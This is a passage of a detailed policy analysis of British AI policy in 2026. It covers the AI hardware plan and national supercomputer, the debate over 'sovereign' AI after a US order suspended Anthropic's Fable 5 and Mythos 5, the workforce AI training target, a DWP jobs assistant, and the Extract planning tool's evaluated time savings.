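The supercomputer project has progressed more slowly. In July 2026 DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) invited research organisations to say whether they could host the machine, with replies due by 10 August. The invitation did not commit DSIT to anything, and a formal selection was to follow. In December the Cabinet Office said that the government was "advancing" the project but named no host.

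DSIT plans to build the machine in two phases. The first, due in early 2028, will contain the hardware from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai and will need up to 10 megawatts of power. The second is due in the financial year 2029/30 and will bring the total to between 20 and 30 megawatts.

BTW Media argued that electricity, more than the choice of chips, could hold the project back. This seems right, because the government can buy chips in stages but cannot as easily speed up a grid connection. A host chosen in early 2027 would have about a year to provide the first 10 megawatts. A university with spare capacity at an existing data centre could probably manage it, but one that needed a new connection would struggle.

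The second chip purchase, worth £250 million, is part of the second phase. Kendall had said the government would wait until the most successful new inference chips had reached the market before buying more, so the purchase's absence from the Cabinet Office's December list of progress isn't evidence of delay. The remaining £350 million of the budget will pay for established suppliers' hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure.

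### The objections

The most obvious complaint is that the sums are tiny compared with American spending. Blackman mentions a deal for Google to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for data-centre capacity. At the exchange rate Reuters used, £400 million would cover about two and a half weeks of those payments. Kendall conceded in 2025 that the original £100 million "sounds small", but said the government was "showing leadership" in areas where Britain could be world-leading. She later compared her approach to British Olympic funding, which concentrated money on the sports most likely to win medals.

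That is a fair answer if the aim is to help a few companies find their first customer, because £49 million is a substantial order for a start-up with no sales. It is much less convincing for the aim Kendall set out at London Tech Week. She said that winning 5% of the world market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion (about £37 billion) a year in the early 2030s. The press release that repeated this figure also cited a government-commissioned study forecasting that the revenue of Britain's whole semiconductor industry will reach about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if growth is high. Kendall's figure is for a slightly later date, but it covers AI chips alone and is still more than twice the high-growth forecast for the entire industry.

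Kendall also cited a precedent from the 1970s, when James Callaghan's Labour government put £50 million into Inmos, a chip start-up in Bristol. She credited it with seeding the chip industries of Bristol and South Wales. Inmos passed to foreign owners in the 1980s, but the example still supports her case because its engineers went on to build other British companies. However, £50 million then would be worth well over £200 million now, so Callaghan's government put more into one company than the new contracts give to three companies.

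A second worry is the timetable, because nobody can specify today what researchers will need in 2030. The government promised that the supercomputer would be "one of the most advanced" for AI in the world when it opens that year, and Kendall told the same conference that some AI capabilities were doubling every four months. The government's best defence is that it is holding back £250 million until it can see which chips succeed, so it doesn't have to choose all of them now. DSIT has also said it will adapt the design as technology changes. This flexibility doesn't help the three winners, whose chips have to be good enough to compete in 2028.

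Raconteur objected in June that the plan did not require the government to buy from British companies. Ministers said only that British firms were "well placed to compete" for the £150 million, and they offered even less assurance about the £250 million. DSIT replied that the plan backed British chip firms "at every stage", which did not quite address the objection. In December, every contract in the first purchase went to a British company. The second purchase remains open to anyone, and much of the £350 million for established hardware will probably go to American suppliers. So far, British designers have secured about a fifth of the supercomputer's budget.

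British chip companies may not stay British-owned either. Raconteur noted that foreign companies already own several leading British chip firms, and the Japanese group SoftBank controls Arm, the largest of them. A contract from the British government may make a start-up more attractive to a foreign buyer. A sale would benefit the founders but work against a policy meant to keep companies in Britain.

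DSIT concedes that the most advanced chip factories are concentrated in a few places abroad and that small companies struggle to get access to them. It says Britain will not try to "replicate every part of global supply chains" but will help designers find reliable manufacturing partners. This is realistic, since a leading-edge factory would cost many times as much as the whole plan. But it limits what the purchase can achieve, because a country that designs its own chips and has them made overseas can still lose its supply in a crisis.

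### The promise to multiply public compute by 20

A year before he announced the chip purchase, Starmer had promised £1 billion to increase Britain's public computing power for AI 20-fold by 2030. The money for the new supercomputer probably comes from that £1 billion. DSIT described the machine as a continuation of its AIRR expansion. The other large item in that expansion is a £250 million contract for cloud computing, which City AM's *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain’s AI chip race* treats as separate from the hardware plan. The supercomputer and the contract together come to exactly £1 billion. If the money does come from the earlier promise, most of what Starmer announced in 2026 was a decision about how to spend money he had promised in 2025.

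Progress on the 20-fold target has been modest. AIRR opened in July 2025 with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and DSIT has since helped to pay for a third, Zenith, also in Cambridge. The cloud contract would let researchers rent computing power from private companies while they wait for the new supercomputer. It was due to start on 23 June 2026, according to DSIT's procurement notice, but at the end of July the department still described the cloud service as forthcoming. Nearly £36 million of the £250 million will go on VAT, leaving about £214 million for computing.

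Ministers report progress in pounds rather than computing power, so it is hard to say how many times larger public capacity has become. The increase is probably far less than 20 times, because the largest addition will not start operating until 2028. The cloud contract is due to end in March 2029, just before the financial year in which the full supercomputer should open. If the supercomputer is late, DSIT will have to extend the contract or researchers will lose the rented capacity before its replacement is ready.

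## What "sovereign" meant, and a test of it four days later

In his speech at Olympia, Starmer used the word "sovereign" twice, once about the country and once about its compute, without defining it. His ministers defined it mostly as bargaining power. Four days after the speech, the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models, and British ministers found that they had little bargaining power.

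### What ministers said it meant

Kendall (2026) gave the fullest definition in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech on 28 April at RUSI, a defence and security institute in London. She said some countries wanted to build every part of AI themselves, from energy and chips to applications, while others wanted institutions and rules that suited their national culture. For Britain, sovereignty meant "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities". She was worried that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% a year earlier. She wanted to make Britain a "keystone", a partner other countries could not do without, by backing British companies and working with other middle-sized powers. She insisted that this would not weaken ties with the United States.

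Her foreword to the AI Hardware Plan applied the same idea to chips. Britain would have "strength, resilience, and strategic leverage" in the areas that mattered most, without copying whole supply chains. DSIT also quoted her more starkly, saying the alternative was "to remain dependent on technologies developed and controlled elsewhere". The foreword also promises to keep working with established global suppliers, though that quote sounds like a call for self-sufficiency.

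Narayan, the AI minister, said at London Tech Week that sovereignty meant Britain having enough leverage to make its own choices about important technologies, without owning every layer of them, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026). Oliver Ilott, a senior DSIT official, told another panel that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country to deploy overseas models in.

Kendall spoke of "greater control and greater leverage" as if they came together, but they are different. Control means Britain can keep a system running whatever anyone else does, while leverage means other countries have a reason not to cut Britain off. In a March Commons debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), an MP summarised the leverage theory with some scepticism, saying that if Britain led the world in protein folding, Google might be less inclined to switch off ChatGPT in a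 row over Greenland. ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, but the example still shows how indirectly leverage works.

MPs on the science committee also criticised the government's reading of sovereignty as leverage in their July report, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the government had refused to list the capabilities it wanted to be sovereign, citing national security. The previous Conservative government had at least offered a way to sort such capabilities, which Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) calls "own-collaborate-access".

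Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister gave the House of Lords five priority areas on 16 June, ranging from health to "compute efficiency and sovereign architecture". Peers had asked her to define "sovereign", but the list only names areas for investment, and one of them uses the word itself.

### Chips, buildings, cloud, models and data

A British hospital that uses an AI tool depends on chips, the data centre that houses them, the cloud service that provides access, the model, and its own data. Losing any one of these can stop the tool working, and locating them in Britain does not guarantee British control. Researchers told MPs in July that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*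 (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through a "control plane", the software that manages the machines and controls who can use them. If those companies or their governments restricted access, servers in Britain could become useless to British customers.

By that measure, much of the investment Starmer praised adds little sovereignty. The Lanarkshire data centre that CoreWeave has leased will increase the 4% but probably not the 0.1%. BT and Nscale, both British, are planning data centres on three BT sites, which have a better claim to be sovereign.

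Data poses a similar problem. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French consent.

| Layer | Britain's position | What the measures in the speech did |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong designers, but leading-edge factories are abroad | Offered designers a customer and a larger testbed |
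| Data centres | Many on British soil, few under British control | Added a public supercomputer |
| Cloud services | American companies dominate | Promised start-ups support through a large infrastructure programme |
| Models | No frontier model of its own | Nothing direct |
| Data | Valuable public records, including the NHS's | Nothing |

The speech therefore did most for chips and public computing. Four days later Britain lost access to models.

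### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions on cyber-security work, for selected organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order that arrived at 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June. The order used export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from both models. The company could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

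The letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In Anthropic's view, the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

British users lost less than the reaction suggested. They had had Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals kept working. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers found their tools disabled, but it does not name any. Few hospitals are likely to have built a new model into their work within three days. *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler,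 2026) reports that some business owners complained online of disruption, and suggests that firms that had begun using Fable 5 would have had to return to earlier models.

Cyber-security teams probably had more to lose. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered defenders in allied countries. When Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July, the American government had cleared Mythos 5 only for organisations in the United States, so British organisations that relied on it had to wait longer. The dispute also extended beyond Anthropic. DW reported that OpenAI had been asked to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

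Narayan said that the world's most advanced AI had been "cut off for everyone in Britain". This was true, and it had been cut off for everyone in America too. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, Downing Street lobbied for a British exemption, but a source told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one. Even an exemption might not have helped immediately, because Anthropic would still have had to distinguish British users from other users.

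Supporters of sovereign AI saw the withdrawal as proof of their case. Hazell, who works on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, called it "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". In *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal*, published on the website ConservativeHome, Holly (2026) said that building domestic AI was the only solution. The lobby group Startup Coalition wanted a bigger programme. Its *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs* called the government's measures the right answers but "of completely the wrong magnitude". Mark Boost, who runs the London cloud company Civo, told Chandler that the government sends 90% of its cloud spending to large American providers and should buy more at home. Boost would gain from that, as start-ups would from a bigger programme. They may still be right about the danger, but that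 would not show that their remedies would work.

### Would British computers have helped?

Britain already had Isambard-AI on 12 June, but its 5,400 advanced chips did not help, because Anthropic does not release the weights of its best models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and it cannot run without them. A machine 20 times the size would not have helped either. Chips and data centres can replace a withdrawn model only if their owner has another model of similar quality to run on them.

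They would also need enough computing capacity for it. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups asked for more than 67 million hours of chip time in three months. Meeting those requests would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months, leaving no capacity for a national backup.

Domestic compute is more useful against a shortage than against a ban. The New Statesman (2026) describes *Europe 2031*, a report published the day before the ban, which predicted that Europeans would lose access because the world's demand for AI would outgrow its computing power. In a shortage, a country with its own machines could at least run a lesser model.

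The quickest way to get such a model is to use an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a copy that is already on a British computer. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Kimi K3, which Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO* (2026) calls powerful, appeared in July, just after the ban ended. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, told peers that the country should not rely on Chinese models "for obvious reasons". Relying on them carries a less obvious risk too, because Washington has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home, as University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) notes. If it asked allies to do the same, one foreign government would have power over both Britain's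 main supply and its fallback. Still, for a company that only needs its software to keep working, a slightly weaker model on a machine it controls is probably the best protection available today.

British developers offer a longer-term alternative. Cosine, which the government's Sovereign AI fund supports, is training a coding model called Lumen Sovereign, which it aimed to deliver in late 2026. BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems are among the organisations helping to shape it. Critics quoted in Improve the News' *UK Invests £1.1B on Sovereign AI at London Tech Week* objected that the project was based on memoranda instead of contracts. Tarassenko proposed a separate national model, led by the Turing Institute, which he said would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A model on that budget could be useful in public services but would be very unlikely to match Fable 5.

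Ineffable Intelligence, another company the fund supports, has far more money. It has raised $1.1 billion, but it has agreed to develop its models on Google's cloud. This is the reverse of the Isambard problem, because British models will be developed on computers that an American company controls.

Britain could also try to secure American models in advance. It would need a copy of the weights running on British machines, because an export order overrides a customer's contract for access. The Surrey researchers, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, recommend something close to this, with frontier models deployed locally. A local copy would keep working after a later ban, though it would stop receiving updates. But Anthropic or OpenAI would have to agree to hand over its most valuable asset, and the American government would have to allow the export.

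Woodward and Rogoyski also want guarantees of access between governments. Britain already had a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, but Taylor's *What happens if America shuts off your AI* notes that it did not keep the models on. Governments at the G7 summit that began on 15 June discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for allies, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. A treaty is the only one of these answers that would give Britain the best American models at little cost. But it would be weakest when Britain needed it most, because Washington would hardly sign one without an exception for national security, the ground it gave on 12 June.

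### Interdependence, and whether it gives leverage

Some critics of the sovereignty programme think it is not sovereign enough, because foreign investors own much of what it supports and foreign factories will make the chips. Others fear it will go too far and leave Britain with closed national systems that are worse than what it could buy.

NCC Group's *News Reaction* (2026), published the day after the speech, addressed the second worry. Kat Sommer of NCC, a British cyber-security company, said that sovereignty "should not be confused with isolationism" and that the aim was to reduce overreliance in critical areas. She was restating the government's position more than criticising it, since Kendall had told RUSI much the same and used the same image of a drawbridge.

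The government's reply to both groups is that dependence is acceptable if it runs both ways. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), written in July for the next prime minister, broadly agreed but was more specific about what to do. It made three proposals:

- Build leverage by removing the shortages of energy, grid connections and laboratory space that stop British industry using AI, and by making safe use of NHS data. On compute, Britain should aim for enough capacity at home for "critical inference", meaning the AI uses it cannot afford to lose, and share any surplus with start-ups, universities and allies.
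- Lead at home through digital identity, better public services and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.
- Pool technology and buying power with allies, and avoid "rickety national silos of technology".

The target for critical inference is the most useful of these because it makes sovereignty measurable. Officials could list the services that must survive a cut-off, work out how much computing power they need, and check whether Britain controls that much. They would still need a model to run. The Oxford researchers suggest that Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea pool their resources to build one, as European countries did with Airbus. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar comparison with Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built because America might deny it GPS. But AI models fall behind within months, while navigation satellites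 stay useful for many years, so the partners would have to keep paying for new models.

Leverage is harder to check, and the evidence from June is discouraging. Britain already had two of its strongest sources of leverage, but neither won it an exemption. Arm's designs were in many of the world's most advanced AI chips, and the AI Security Institute had tested both Anthropic models before release. A government has leverage only if it can credibly threaten to withhold something, and Britain could hardly block Arm's exports without damaging its own most valuable company. The hardware plan in fact offers to help chip firms get export licences. Its defenders can fairly answer that the new chips are not due to run in the national supercomputer until 2028, so June was too early to test them. But to give Britain leverage, those chips would have to become much harder to replace than Arm's designs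 are now.

Britain may have gained more from its expertise than from its hardware. In October the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to reports in *The Telegraph*. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain. The institute's skill could be one reason for it, since American developers also benefit from its tests. But Washington was able to impose the block, which shows that Britain depends on the United States even for its ability to judge the risks for itself.

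It has also begun to affect which laws ministers think they can pass. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

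## Work: the pledge to train 7.5 million people and the AI jobs tool

Starmer gave two main reasons to believe AI would not leave working people behind. He said 1.7 million workers had already received AI training, and he announced an AI tool to help unemployed people find jobs. But the training figure counts courses, so it overstates how many people were trained. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not appear to have published any results from its trial of the jobs tool by December 2026.

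### Courses and people

Starmer set his training target at London Tech Week in June 2025. According to the press release *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*, 7.5 million workers, about a fifth of the workforce, would gain essential AI skills by 2030. Eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Barclays and BT, agreed to provide free training materials. The training would focus on using chatbots and similar systems at work.

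The government raised the target to 10 million on 28 January 2026 (*AI Skills Boost explainer*, 2026). Another 13 organisations joined the programme, including the NHS. In June, Starmer still gave the target as 7.5 million, while Kendall said 10 million on the same day. He may have been recalling his own promise. PwC UK (2026), which designed the programme's website, the AI Skills Hub, was also still quoting 7.5 million on the day the target rose. But the old target made his progress look better, since 1.7 million is 23% of 7.5 million and 17% of 10 million.

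Starmer and Kendall also described the 1.7 million figure differently in their speeches. Starmer said "1.7 million workers" had received training, whereas Kendall said 1.7 million courses had been delivered as of April. Kendall's version is almost certainly right, because the earlier total that DSIT gave in *AI Skills Boost* (2026) also counted courses, with 1,001,147 completed by January. Anyone who took three courses counts three times in that total.

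DSIT may not know how many people it has trained. When an MP asked how it tracked how many individuals took courses through the hub, the department gave no method in its written answer of 5 June. It said only that the hub had 65,965 registered learners on 24 April. That is about 4% of 1.7 million, so most of the training must have happened on the companies' own websites or in their workplaces. If the average learner took two courses, the programme would have reached 850,000 people, or 11% of Starmer's target.

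### What counts as a course

The shortest courses take less than 20 minutes. They teach people to use AI for drafting text, creating content and administrative tasks, according to the January press release, *Free AI training for all*. *UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers* (McCann, 2026) reports that other courses take nine hours. The January total counted a 20-minute introduction the same as a long technical course. It also included advanced training in data science and machine learning, courses that the partner companies gave their own staff, and One Big Thing, the government's training drive for civil servants.

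Skills England, the government's skills agency, has checked some of the courses against a benchmark of basic AI skills for work. Computer Weekly's *The UK government’s AI skills programme betrays UK workers* counted 14 of these. In *AI Skills Boost*, the agency's chair, Smith (2026), presented the benchmark as support for the training offer. Anyone who completes one of the approved courses receives a virtual badge, which is evidence that they finished the course but not that they can use AI well. Some courses may include a test, but the government does not report scores.

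The rest of the hub is more mixed. In *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, Patel (2026) found more than 590 courses on it, including master's degrees, and about 60% of them charged a fee. Nearly all the courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon were free. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told Patel the site was hard to navigate and risked becoming "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses".

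Pember was also thinking of the Skills Toolkit, an earlier website that directed people to free digital and numeracy courses. The Department for Education spent more than £1 million on it in 2020. Its published figures counted some web hits as registrations and counted some people as having completed a course after they looked at a page for three minutes. FE Week reported that the department later added a warning that a completion might mean only that someone had opened the material. There is no evidence that AI Skills Boost counts in the same way, but outsiders cannot check because DSIT says a breakdown by company or course would be commercially sensitive.

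It is also unclear how much of the training happened because of the pledge. When Starmer launched the programme in June 2025, Microsoft said it was already training a million people in Britain that year. In January 2026 it put its total at more than 1.5 million people, about 50% more than the number of courses all 11 partners had reported to DSIT. Microsoft must have been counting over a longer period or including training that DSIT left out. The companies were running large training schemes before the government asked them to, and seven of the 11 are American firms with products to sell. A worker who takes a course in Google's Gemini learns a useful skill but also becomes more likely to buy from an American company, which fits poorly with the speech's talk of sovereignty.

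### What being on schedule would mean

If every course represented a different worker, the programme would be ahead of schedule. After the speech, it would have had 5.8 million workers left to train to reach the 7.5 million target, or about 1.3 million a year to the end of 2030. The 10 million target would require about 1.8 million a year. The partners delivered 1.7 million courses in less than 11 months, a pace of roughly 1.9 million a year. They delivered about 700,000 of those between January and April, a faster rate than before. The increase may have come from the new partners attracting more learners or adding courses they were already running.

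Ministers could therefore hit even the higher target by their own count and still know very little about whether workers were better off. To find out, they would need to compare people who took the courses with similar people who did not, and see which group was more likely to stay in work, earn more or move to better jobs. DSIT has promised to monitor the programme's economic returns. For now it assumes that training raises a worker's output by 1%, which across 10 million workers comes to more than £7.5 billion a year, a figure it calls "highly uncertain". DSIT also cites International Monetary Fund research linking AI skills in Britain to wages 7.5–8% higher within the same occupation, but that premium probably reflects much deeper skills than a 20-minute course can teach.

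There is still a reasonable case for short courses. In January the government said only 21% of British workers felt confident using AI at work, and just one in six businesses was using it in mid-2025. A brief free introduction could get a nervous beginner started at very little public cost. It would be much less useful to someone whose employer no longer needs them. Drafting text and routine administration make up a large part of many junior office jobs, so a course that teaches an employee to do them faster may also let the employer manage with fewer juniors.

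### The "jobcentre in your pocket"

The Independent described the jobs tool as a 24-hour online assistant that gives guidance on careers and job applications and includes a "CV builder". Officials hoped it would serve as a "jobcentre in your pocket". The Star's *Starmer to roll out UK job centre tools to beat AI work threat* (2026) reported that the DWP would trial the assistant for three months.

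Starmer did not say who had built the AI jobs tool. Anthropic had agreed to develop an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, that would first serve jobseekers, offering them personalised career advice and directing them to training. The descriptions are similar, so the two could be the same project, but the government does not seem to have publicly connected them.

A three-month trial that began in June should have finished in September, but its outcome is hard to establish. The DWP had been testing a broader digital service since September 2025 and planned to launch a combined jobs and careers service in England in October 2026, according to the government's online roadmap, *Jobs and careers service*. The assistant would fit into that service, although the roadmap does not mention it. On 26 October the employment minister, Andrew Western, told an MP that the service had no approved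 budget yet and that he hoped to deliver as much of the reform as possible by the end of the parliament. His answer (UK Parliament, *Jobcentres*, 2026) did not mention the assistant either, though the MP had not asked about it.

Meanwhile, the government has started other projects with a similar purpose. In August it announced a pilot in Barnsley, South Yorkshire, to teach jobseekers to use AI to search for vacancies, tailor CVs and prepare for interviews (*Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work*). In November it agreed to send its own AI engineers to Liverpool to build tools for 16- to 24-year-olds, with work starting in January 2027. The Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) says trained advisers will always make the decisions about a young person's support. If the June trial had gone very well,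 ministers would probably have said so when they announced the Liverpool project, though none of this proves that it failed.

A good assistant could help people find vacancies they would have missed, which matters where employers are short of staff. But it cannot create vacancies, so where jobs are scarce, giving every applicant a better CV would not increase the number of people hired.

### AI and young people's jobs

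The number of young people without work is high. SME Web reported that an estimated 1,012,000 young people were not in education, employment or training in January to March 2026, 55,000 more than in the previous quarter. Alan Milburn, a former Labour health secretary, warned in an interim review that one in six young people could be in this position within five years.

These figures do not show how much of the problem AI has caused. They include young people who are too ill to work or are caring for relatives, and Milburn's final report, *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), has chapters on education, health and welfare as well as the labour market. So few businesses used AI in mid-2025 that its direct effect on hiring by then was probably limited. But larger companies use AI more than the smallest ones, and an employer can stop recruiting graduates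 before it has AI in place because it expects AI to do their work. A better test would track entry-level vacancies in the jobs most exposed to AI against vacancies elsewhere.

Ministers were still setting up the bodies that might do this. They launched an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January. In June they added an AI Economics Institute and the Early Careers Jobs Alliance of unions and employers. The alliance was to map how entry-level work was changing and publish its first report in the autumn. Kendall was franker about the risk than Starmer, telling the AI Adoption Summit that "some jobs are at risk" and that the effect on early careers was a main cause of public concern.

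### What the government offered, and what others asked for

In an answer of 1 September, published as UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026), Western set out the help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. They can see a work coach at a jobcentre, take the free AI courses and perhaps join a scheme that combines training with a work placement. He also mentioned £187 million for "digital and AI learning". Under the breakdown the government gave in June 2025, about £145 million of that was for undergraduates, master's students and PhD researchers and another £24 million was for secondary schools, so very little would reach mid-career workers who had lost their jobs.

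Younger people have a firmer promise, because the Youth Guarantee that Starmer cited now includes jobs. From the end of November 2026, eligible people aged 18 to 24 who claim Universal Credit and are looking for work can get a fully funded job for six months, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *90,000 young people furthest from work to be given guaranteed job* (2026). The 90,000 places equal about one in 11 of the young people who were out of work and education in early 2026. School leavers who complete one of Kendall's summer bootcamps are also guaranteed an apprenticeship, though the scheme began only in the North West.

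The government and employers have committed to around 20,000 entry-level technology jobs a year (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan*, 2026). How much this helps people starting their careers depends on how many of these jobs employers would have offered anyway.

This partly meets the unions' demands. In January Mike Clancy, general secretary of the Prospect union, asked for a coordinated workforce plan. He feared that companies that cut junior and graduate jobs now would run short of experienced staff later. That argument for protecting entry-level work is stronger than sympathy for the young because it appeals to employers' interests. Kendall made Clancy co-chair of the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, but its first task is research.

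Others wanted the government to pay employers to train people. The Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, argued in September that British workers did not yet have the skills to make full use of AI. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026) puts the possible productivity gain at up to £80 billion by 2035. *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the researchers called for a Skills Tax Credit. Employers know which skills their staff need, so a credit could pay for more relevant training than a general online course. It would also cost the Treasury far more, and some of the money would go to companies for training they had already planned.

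Clancy also asked for workers to have "a real voice" in how employers introduce AI. The Institute for the Future of Work, which studies how technology changes jobs, made a similar case in its *June Newsletter* (2026), drawing on case studies of eight organisations where success depended on good job design. It welcomed a new government prize for employers who adopt AI in ways that strengthen workers' abilities. Kendall agreed that workers should have a say and said employers should be talking to their staff and unions, but she did not propose to require it.

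## Public services: tutors, diagnoses, courts and planning

Most of what Starmer offered workers was still to come, so he used public services as evidence that AI was already helping people. He said AI was "delivering faster diagnoses in our NHS", reducing court backlogs and speeding up planning decisions, and that people across Britain were feeling these benefits "right now". He gave no figures and named no tools. The NHS claim is the best supported. The planning tools had barely come into use when he spoke, and the court backlog was at a record high.

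### Extract and the hundred records a day

Extract, which Starmer announced at the 2025 conference, has the most published evidence of the planning tools. English councils hold large archives of old documents that restrict what people can do with land and buildings. Extract handles three kinds: conservation areas, which protect the character of a neighbourhood; Article 4 directions, which remove the right to make certain changes without planning permission; and tree preservation orders. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers in DSIT, built Extract with the housing ministry, using Google's Gemini model.

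A council officer uploads a scan of the document. Extract finds the map in the scan and lines it up with a modern digital map by matching place names, roads and buildings. It then traces the protected area or trees and converts the outlines into coordinates. It also copies the text and dates, including handwriting. The officer checks each part against the original and corrects any errors.

Starmer said in 2025 that Extract could process a hundred records a day, when "the usual average up till now is five". The figure of a hundred came from trials in three councils. According to the government's press release, *PM unveils AI breakthrough to slash planning delays* (2025), Extract took three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand. At that speed Extract would process a hundred records in five hours, while a person taking an hour and a half per record would finish five in a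 seven-and-a-half-hour day. Starmer therefore compared a person doing the whole job with software doing only the first part, and left out the officer's check of the result.

The Incubator for AI's later *Extract evaluation* included the time spent checking the tool's drafts. It tested Extract on 413 documents that councils had already digitised, and drew on six months of research with more than 30 planning authorities. Extract produced a draft in two minutes on average. Between 59% and 72% of drafts should need only minor edits, which took officers 5 to 20 minutes, and the rest need more work. Overall, the team estimated that Extract cuts the time councils spend creating digital records by 40–55%.

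At that rate, a council with about 600 documents would need 260 hours of work instead of 515. One person would get through about 17 records a day with Extract and about nine without it. Doubling an officer's output is a good result for a free tool, but Starmer had claimed a twentyfold increase.

Extract's accuracy depends heavily on the type of document. It should map 81–89% of conservation areas well, but only 40–58% of Article 4 directions, which are often older and can cover open land with few landmarks. It should map 58–72% of tree preservation orders well, and these make up most of the archive. When the team ran the whole test set three times, Extract mapped 22% of documents badly every time.

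The evaluators had an interest in the result because they were assessing their own tool, but they were frank about its limits. They said it was unsuitable as an automated system and that they had little confidence in the time savings, because they had watched only a few users in test conditions. The test documents may also have been easier than the ones councils have yet to digitise. On the other hand, the team assumed that a poor draft saves no time, although even the poor drafts in its tests were partly right.

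The government kept its promise to offer Extract to every council in England by spring 2026. It launched the tool in Liverpool on 4 June, four days before Starmer's speech. *Extract is here* (2026), a post on the housing ministry's MHCLG Digital blog, reported on 17 June that 50 planning authorities were using it and that it had processed more than 1,000 documents. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 190,000 to 240,000 such documents that the evaluation estimated exist in England. The government had also said it would expand Extract to every type of planning document, aiming to help councils digitise them all by the end of 2026. At launch it handled three types, and the ministry was preparing a small pilot for two more.

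### From a digitised record to a planning decision

Even a twentyfold improvement in digitising would barely speed up a single decision. For example, a homeowner might want to build an extension near a protected tree when the council has the tree preservation order only on paper.

1. Digitising the order by hand takes about 52 minutes, which is 515 hours divided by 600 documents.
2. At 20 times the speed it would take under three minutes, a saving of about 49 minutes. On the evaluation's own figures the saving would be about 26 minutes.
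3. The council has eight weeks to decide the application. That is 40 working days, or 300 working hours.
4. Saving 49 minutes out of 300 hours shortens the wait by less than 0.3%.

The application spends most of the eight weeks waiting for an officer to reach it and for neighbours to comment, and Extract shortens neither wait. The council also digitises each order only once. If this order has already been digitised, Extract saves no time on the application, although the officer still benefits from having the order on screen.

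The government's own figures lead to a similar result. Its June 2026 announcement, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, said officers spend an estimated 250,000 hours a year checking old documents, and that England has around 350,000 planning applications a year. Eliminating the task would therefore save an average of 43 minutes per application. The announcement also said Extract would save the average council around 255 hours, a little under seven weeks of one person's time. This is a one-off saving from digitising the council's whole archive.

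Small time savings could still shorten waits if officers used them to clear the backlog. The official statistics, *Planning applications in England* (2026), show that councils began the year with 107,500 applications on hand, 57% more than they decided in the next three months. But ministers said they wanted officers to spend the saved time on complex cases such as new housing. That may be the better use, but families waiting for permission to convert a loft would then see little change.

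The statistics do not show that decisions were already getting faster. In January to March 2026, councils decided 56% of applications in the category that includes most home improvements within eight weeks, down two percentage points from a year earlier. For minor developments the share was 38%, down one point. Councils had received 10% fewer applications, which should have made the deadline easier to meet. These figures predate Extract's launch, so they don't measure how well it works, but they are evidence against Starmer's claim that decisions were getting faster "right now".

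### PlanAssist

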